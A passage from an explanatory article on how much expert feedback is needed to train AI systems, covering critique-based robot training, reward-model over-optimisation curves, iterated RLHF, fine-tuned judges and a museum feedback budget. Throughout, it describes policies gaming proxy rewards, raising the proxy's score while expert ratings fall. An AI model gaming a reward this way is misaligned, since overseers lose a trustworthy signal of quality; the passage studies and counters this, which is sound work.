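| Demonstrations and written critiques | 47.2% | 80.4% |

The single reward and the categories came from the same descriptions as the critiques. Critiques worked better than the single reward on both tasks, but simple categories worked as well as critiques for closing the box. Much of the benefit on that task seems to come from keeping different kinds of information separate, which a form with three tick-box questions could also do.

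On the box task, the team also tried each phrase separately. The judgement of the action raised success to 69.6%, and the advice on how to move raised it to 67.6%. That gap is well within the variation between runs. Using both phrases raised success to 74.4%, and adding the progress phrase raised it to 80.4%. Saying what went wrong and saying how to fix it seem to help about equally, and to help more when combined.

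The critiques had to be accurate to help. When the researchers shuffled them among the actions, the success rate fell to 55.6%, about the same as with demonstrations alone. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model, was a poor substitute for someone who knows how the arm should move. Its critiques gave a success rate of 55.2% and agreed with the program's advice on movement only 18.8% of the time.

The program wrote all of these critiques from measurements such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper, so it already contained much of the knowledge that an operator would provide. The results show that a policy can learn more from a structured critique than from a single number, but they don't show how well it would learn from an operator's less consistent remarks.

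### Time to judge, cost to produce, and the real outcome

These cases differ in which step is expensive and in whether anyone can later check the judgement against reality.

| Output | Time to judge | Cost of producing it | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated movement | Seconds | Very low | Immediate for a game score, none for the look of a backflip |
| Molecule | Short for an instinctive choice, longer with project data | Low for a design, high for a physical sample | Laboratory tests, then clinical trials |
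| Music | At least the length of the clip | Low | Listeners' reactions |
| Image | Seconds for a choice, longer for marking faults | Low | Viewers' reactions |
| Physical robot movement | About as long as the movement | Robot time and possible damage | Often immediate |

When outputs are quick to produce, judging them becomes the bottleneck. *MolVE* is a tool for reviewing AI-designed molecules, built for generators that propose thousands of candidates per second. Many of these candidates still need an expert's attention after automatic filtering, so quick comparisons make sense. With a physical robot, each attempt takes time and may break something, so it is worth asking the operator for a correction and an explanation as well as a verdict.

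The expert's most useful role depends on what can be measured later. A camera or sensor can often detect whether the lid is on the box, so a robot operator is most useful for helping the policy succeed sooner. A chemist is most useful for predicting laboratory results, which a trainer can then use to find out which chemists predict well. Van den Broek and colleagues recommend tracking how many designs are made and how many of those are then tested. Music has no equivalent test. Sales and repeat plays measure what listeners chose, but if a composer thinks a popular song is bad, no measurement can settle whether the model should learn from the composer or the listeners.

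## How much feedback is needed before learning stabilises

A simulated robot learned a backflip from 900 comparisons, while Google collected 300,000 to improve a music generator. The tasks account for much of the difference, but "enough" can also mean different things. Learning can stabilise in three senses:

1. The expert's rating of the outputs levels off.
2. The proxy reward's agreement with the expert stops changing.
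3. Further training against the proxy no longer lowers the expert's rating.

A training run can meet one of these conditions but not another. Suppose an editor rates a new batch of stories every 200 training steps, and the trainer measures agreement by correlating the editor's scores with the proxy's.

| Step | Proxy's score | Editor's rating | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 0.60 |
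| 200 | 70 | 58 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 82 | 60 | 0.30 |
| 600 | 90 | 60 | 0.15 |
| 800 | 96 | 52 | 0.15 |

Agreement is still falling between steps 400 and 600, even though the editor's rating is level and the run looks finished. The rating starts to fall soon after. After step 600, agreement is steady but too low to stop further training from making the stories worse. The proxy's score, the only column the trainer can fill in without the editor, rises throughout.

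*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a real run of this kind, with two large reward models in place of human experts. The experts' score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat until training ended at step 600. The share of the proxy's gain that the experts' score did not match grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Training past the peak did no measurable harm, but the proxy kept becoming a worse guide to the experts' score.

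### The curve of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the standard description of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of outputs. They then trained policies against these proxies and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true score.

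The true score rose and then fell along a curve:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gain in true score since training began. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, so it measures how far the policy has moved. A larger α means a faster gain, and a larger β means that the proxy becomes misleading sooner. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve gives these values:

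| Distance d | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0.07 | −1.25 |

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 4.5 here, and falls back to zero at 2.7 times that distance, whatever the values of α and β. Because β is in the exponent, a slightly better proxy can make a large difference. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the best gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

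Over-optimisation can also happen without training, when a proxy is used only to pick the best of many outputs. Gao and colleagues show which answers one small proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, it picked "A sponge". Out of 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The large model scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy picked an answer about potholes, which the large model scored even higher than the sponge. The experiment treats the large model's scores as the "true" ones, but they are also only a model's estimates.

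### How many comparisons a proxy needs

For a proxy of a given size, more comparisons gave higher true scores and less over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons, but they did find a minimum of about 2,000, below which proxies of every size predicted choices little better than chance and training against them produced almost no improvement.

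Training repeatedly on the same comparisons didn't remove the need for this minimum. A proxy that guesses at random has an average penalty of 0.693 per pair. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the penalty to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies improved faster after the minimum but didn't need substantially fewer comparisons to reach it. The team warns that this last result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

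Human experts would probably need to make more than 2,000 comparisons, because people are inconsistent, whereas the large model always chose the output it scored higher. However, a current language model can often grade a story tolerably well before it has seen any expert feedback.

### Fresh feedback and limits on drift

The curve also predicts a larger gain from collecting feedback in rounds. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, the final gain increases by β d log k. In the example above, covering a distance of 8 in one round gains 1.35, while four rounds of distance 2 gain 1.45 each, or 5.8 in total. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

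Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small language models and 1,000 new comparisons per round, again labelled by a larger reward model. After one round, the true score turned negative once the policy had moved far enough, but after four rounds it stayed positive over the same distance. Improvement slowed after the third round, although the formula would have predicted another equal gain, and some over-optimisation remained at the end.

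The most reliable procedure was to train each new proxy on all comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from the original model. Policies trained further from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better proxy. A trainer should therefore save copies of the policy during training, because new feedback may come too late to fix the current one.

Another protection is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Wang and colleagues credit this penalty for the flat score in their run. Across their main runs, the true score never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping, in that it kept the policy from moving too far but did not raise the score the policy could reach at a given distance from the starting model. A penalty can therefore make further training harmless without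 improving the proxy.

More feedback makes the proxy better, but with diminishing returns. When Wang and colleagues used proxies to pick the best of 64 answers, the hollow share of the gain was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. The first fourfold increase in comparisons reduced the hollow share by 17 percentage points, and the second reduced it by 8.

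Some newer methods train the policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to results from such methods, judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

### A model expert, two tasks and a loop

All these studies used comparisons. Ye and Benton measured how many written critiques a policy needs for two tasks, writing short stories and planning experiments. They used Claude models in place of human experts to give each output a detailed critique and a score out of 100.

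The story policy was Qwen3-8B, with 500 topics for training and 150 for testing. The research policy was Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 300 real AI safety project proposals for training and another 60 for testing. Each judge model started as a copy of the policy, so the expert was much more capable than the judge.

Training directly on the expert's scores, using roughly 100,000 expert samples, raised the expert's average rating by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The researchers define each gain as 100% and report what share of it methods using fewer expert samples recovered. Longer training made the outputs too similar to one another, so the researchers chose by hand when to stop, and every percentage below depends on that choice.

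The cheapest methods changed only the judge's prompt. For stories, the loop with rubrics worked like this:

1. The current policy writes stories, and the expert grades them.
2. The expert model writes 20 candidate rubrics, each based on ten graded stories and on where the judge's grades differed from the expert's.
3. The judge tries each rubric on 800 graded stories. The trainer keeps the three rubrics that agree best with the expert and averages their scores.
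4. The policy trains against this proxy for 50 steps.
5. The expert grades 100 new stories. If the average rating has not dropped by more than one standard deviation, the policy trains for another 50 steps. Otherwise, the loop starts again with fresh stories and new rubrics.

In the fine-tuning version, the judge's weights change too. It first learns to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores for an initial set of outputs. The policy then trains for a few hundred steps, the expert grades a batch of its new outputs, and the judge trains on those grades before the policy continues.

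### What each method recovered

| Proxy reward | Expert samples, stories | Gain recovered | Expert samples, research | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the expert's instructions only | Checks only | 8% | Checks only | 39% |
| Judge with rubrics | About 3,000 | Up to 35% | About a thirtieth of direct training | About 35% |
| Fine-tuned judge, small sets | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | About 80% | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | 100% |
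| Fine-tuned judge, large sets | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | 100% | 6,000, then 3,000 per round | 100% |
| No proxy, expert scores everything | About 100,000 | 100% | About 100,000 | 100% |

Writing a rubric took ten graded stories, but testing whether it worked took hundreds more. Most of the 3,000 samples went to choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation. Nearly all the improvement came early, and after the first update new rubrics raised the expert's rating little. Later in the run, the expert's rating sometimes fell even while the proxy still partly agreed with the expert.

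On the research task, rubrics did no better than the judge's original instructions. Even without a rubric, Haiku 4.5 judged research plans much better than Qwen3-8B judged stories. It therefore makes sense to test a strong judge without expert guidance before paying for a rubric.

Putting complete graded examples in the judge's prompt worked less well than rubrics in most versions. The exception was giving the judge two graded stories on the same topic as the one it was grading. This recovered about 35% of the gain for stories, with about 5,000 expert samples, but brought no improvement on the research task. Improving the policy's own prompt without changing any weights recovered nothing for stories and 25% for research.

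Fine-tuning the judge worked far better, but it needed many critiques. With only a few, the judge agreed with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning. Agreement rose above its starting level only with more samples and repeated passes, so the researchers recommend a large initial set. A trainer with 200 critiques should probably put them in a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them.

For stories, an intermediate version used 9,000 samples at first and 4,500 per round. It recovered about 80%, about the same as the small version, which used a third as many samples. Ye and Benton attribute the shortfall mainly to unstable training in later rounds. They kept the training settings the same in every version to make the versions comparable, so better settings might have closed some of the gap without more feedback.

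Each method had only one or two runs. Two runs with identical data but different random seeds could over-optimise at noticeably different points, so the difference between 35% and 39% on the research task means little. The gap between 35% and 80% on stories is much harder to explain by chance.

The expert was Claude, which wrote thousands of long critiques to a consistent standard, whereas human editors tire, disagree and write less. The story runs also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Such a penalty might have delayed over-optimisation and reduced the number of checks, but the study did not test this.

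### Why the later critiques mattered

Ye and Benton saved the fine-tuned judge from each round and used each one to train a new policy from the beginning. Policies trained against the second and third judges recovered the full gain, but the policy trained against the first judge, which had learned only from the starting policy's stories, did not.

All these judges agreed with the expert about equally well on stories by the starting policy. The difference appeared only after several hundred steps of training, when the stories had changed, so a test on the starting policy's outputs would have missed the later judges' advantage. This is evidence for on-policy feedback, but the later judges had also seen more critiques in total, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

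### Scores without critiques, and critiques without scores

The theory discussed earlier predicts that critiques teach more per expert sample than scores. To test this, Ye and Benton trained a judge on the expert's scores alone, using as many samples as the large fine-tuning version, 20,000 at first and 10,000 per round. After every update, the judge agreed well with the expert again, but the policy over-optimised within 200 steps. The judge trained on both critiques and scores remained reliable far longer and led to the full gain.

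They also tried using critiques without scores. The judge saw the expert's critique while it graded a story, and wrote its own reasoning and score. The researchers removed any gradings that mentioned the critique, then trained the judge to produce the remaining ones without seeing the critique. With 3,000 initial samples and 1,500 per round, this recovered about 80% of the gain, the same as training on critiques and scores together.

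For these stories, the expert's score added nothing beyond what the judge could infer from the critique. Leaving out the score would be useful with human experts, who may find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to choose between 62 and 65.

However, the two kinds of judge differed in more than their training data. The judge trained on scores produced a number immediately, through an extra output layer, while the others wrote out their reasoning before grading. Reasoning before grading may explain some of the extra robustness, regardless of who supplied the training examples. A fairer test would let a judge reason freely and reward it only for matching the expert's score. The comparison also covers just one task, with very few runs.

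### Predicting whether a proxy will work

Training a policy to find out whether a proxy works is expensive, so Ye and Benton looked for a cheaper test. In one small training step, the policy makes each output more or less likely in proportion to the advantage that the proxy gives it. The expected change in the expert's rating is then roughly

ΔJ ≈ η × average(A_expert × A_proxy)

where η is the size of the step, and the two A's are the advantages that an output would get from the expert's scores and from the proxy's.

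By the expert's scores, the four stories had advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the proxy swaps the best two, the average product of its advantages and the expert's is 0.80, and training should still help. If the proxy instead puts the worst story first and leaves the others in order, its advantages for the same four stories are 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 and 1.34. The average product is then −0.20, so overrating that one story should be enough to make training lower the expert's rating.

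In practice the estimate was too optimistic, usually predicting improvement even while the expert's rating was falling. The researchers suggest this happened because ratings can collapse suddenly, for instance when stories become incoherent or far too long, and a formula for small steps doesn't capture this. The test was more useful for choosing between similar proxies, since rubrics whose scores matched the expert's ratings more closely at the start usually led to better policies. However, a clear measurement takes about 1,000 expert samples.

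### Choosing which outputs to show the expert

Ye and Benton found that asking the expert about stories the judge seemed likely to grade poorly, rather than random ones, did not make the judge agree better with the expert. One method selected the stories on which the judge's repeated scores varied most, and another selected those on which the judge and expert disagreed most. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same stories than between selection methods.

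Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, found a large benefit from carefully selecting which answers to get feedback on. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model had 100 small networks attached, each of which predicted which of two answers a person would choose. The team asked for feedback on the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most.

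The team needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a conventional method that used 200,000. They selected pairs of answers that would teach the reward model the most, and updated both it and the model it trains after every 64 choices. For example, one prompt asked whether a remark about water in food was positive or negative. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral" would teach the reward model far more than a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

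Selection explains only part of this tenfold saving. The conventional method used only answers from the starting policy, and continuously updating the models worked better even with random pairs. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both simulated the choices and evaluated the results, so the experiment used no new human feedback. The paper's figure of a thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation.

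The two findings are compatible. A rubric can draw on only a handful of graded stories, so random variation in its wording matters more than which stories the expert saw. When thousands of choices update a model's weights, better selection can make more of a difference. Neither study tested selection for critiques used in fine-tuning, the combination a trainer would most want to know about.

### Volume depends on where the feedback is stored

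The amount of feedback grows roughly with how deeply the system has to absorb it.

| Where the feedback is stored | Example | Expert feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable memory | Databricks assistant | 32 comments | Adherence to expectations rose from 12% to nearly 80% |
| Written instructions | Salesforce generator | At least 15 reviewed changes per cycle | Fewer repeated comments |
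| Rubric | Vanguard query rewriter | About 100 graded rewrites | About 2 points more successful searches |
| Judge's prompt, with checks | Ye and Benton's stories | About 3,000 critiques | Up to 35% of the possible gain |
| Fine-tuned judge | Ye and Benton's stories | 3,000 critiques, then 1,500 per round | About 80% of the possible gain |
| Reward model trained on choices | Novartis molecules | More than 5,000 comparisons | Accuracy still rising on held-out data |
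| No proxy | Ye and Benton's stories | About 100,000 scores | 100% by definition |

The rows differ in task and measure, so they don't show that memory is a hundred times more efficient than fine-tuning. The Databricks assistant had to follow stated preferences, whereas Ye and Benton's policy had to learn to write better. Teaching a skill that nobody can put into a sentence takes many more examples than teaching a rule that fits in one. The Vanguard reward also relied mostly on known answers.

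The Salesforce system shows how feedback can level off in an ordinary workplace. Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop* describes a program that writes "skills", which are folders of instructions for AI agents. Colleagues review each skill before merging it into the company's collection. Every week, an automated process looks for comments that reviewers keep repeating and adds the lessons to the program's instructions. It makes at most five improvements per cycle.

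The process runs only when at least 15 new skills have been merged since it last ran, because a smaller sample might reflect one reviewer's personal style. In its first six cycles it changed the instructions only twice, which Sechdeva takes as a sign that the program was running out of things to fix. That may be right, but three of the cycles stopped because there was too little new material, so a lack of comments could also mean that there were few submissions.

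When the company changed its conventions before the seventh cycle, reviewers flagged the same outdated guidance in five skills, and the process made five more changes. Levelling off therefore depends on the experts' standards staying the same. Most of these standards were rules about names, formats and scope, and Sechdeva warns that the approach breaks down when quality is purely a matter of taste.

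OpenAI's InstructGPT is a historical reference point for large-scale training. Jan Leike, who worked on it, writes in the blog post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that it used about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. The policy wrote one output per episode. (The 33,000 mentioned earlier counts prompts, and one prompt can produce several comparisons.) Leike remarks that people could have labelled every episode by hand. At one minute each, that would take 5,000 hours, but a story or research plan takes much longer to judge.

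### A feedback budget for a new task

Suppose a museum wants a model to write 100-word labels for its objects. A curator needs five minutes to read a label, write a short critique and give a score out of 100. The numbers below are based on Ye and Benton's small fine-tuning version, which used the fewest resources of the versions that recovered most of the gain on both of their tasks.

| Use of the curators' time | Labels graded | Hours |
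|---|---|---|
| Trial run: 100 labels to write a rubric, then three checks of 100 | 400 | 33 |
| Rating of the starting policy | 100 | 8 |
| Initial critiques to fine-tune the judge | 3,000 | 250 |
| Checks of 100 labels, five in each of four stretches of training | 2,000 | 167 |
| Fresh critiques for three updates of the judge | 4,500 | 375 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **833** |

At $100 an hour, this costs about $83,000. Having curators score 100,000 labels directly would cost ten times as much.

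The trial run comes first because it may make the later steps unnecessary. In it, the museum briefly trains the policy against a judge with a rubric and also checks how well the judge does without one. If the labels are already good enough, the curators can stop, having spent 33 hours.

For the checks, the museum sets aside 25 objects and has the policy write four labels for each. The judge never trains on these labels, because training on them would make it look more accurate than it is. The museum uses the same objects for every check so that an unusually easy set doesn't look like progress. The curators shouldn't know which version of the policy wrote a label.

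Small changes in the average rating will be noise. Say that scores for the same object vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of 100 scores then has a standard error of about 1 point, and the difference between two averages has one of about 1.4. By chance alone, a check will come out at least 3 points below an earlier one about 2% of the time. Over 20 checks, however, the chance of at least one such false alarm is almost 30%. When a rating drops by 3 points, the curators should therefore grade another 100 labels before anyone acts on it. The museum could then use these rules:

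1. Train for 100 steps, save a copy of the policy and run a check.
2. If a second batch confirms a drop of at least 3 points from the best rating, return to the copy with that rating. Otherwise, continue until step 500.
3. Collect 1,500 fresh critiques and update the judge. After a drop, some of these should be on labels that the judge overrated, so that it learns to recognise the trick.
4. Stop when two updates in a row fail to raise the best rating by 3 points, or when the budget runs out.

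The check results show whether the judge's agreement with the curators has changed. A clear measurement takes about 1,000 paired scores, or two stretches of training at 500 each. None of the rules uses the judge's own score, because it will probably rise whether or not the labels improve.

The museum should keep another 500 gradings, or 42 hours, in reserve. If the policy has learned unwanted behaviour during training, the museum can train a new one from the starting model against the final judge. This requires new checks but no new critiques.

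The budget depends most on how long each critique takes. For catalogue essays that take 15 minutes each to judge, the same plan would need 2,500 hours, so the museum might use a rubric instead and accept a smaller improvement. Real curators will also disagree more than a single model did in Ye and Benton's experiments, so the museum may need more critiques than the table lists. Having two curators independently grade the first 100 labels in the trial run can help the museum spot this disagreement early, and adds about eight hours.
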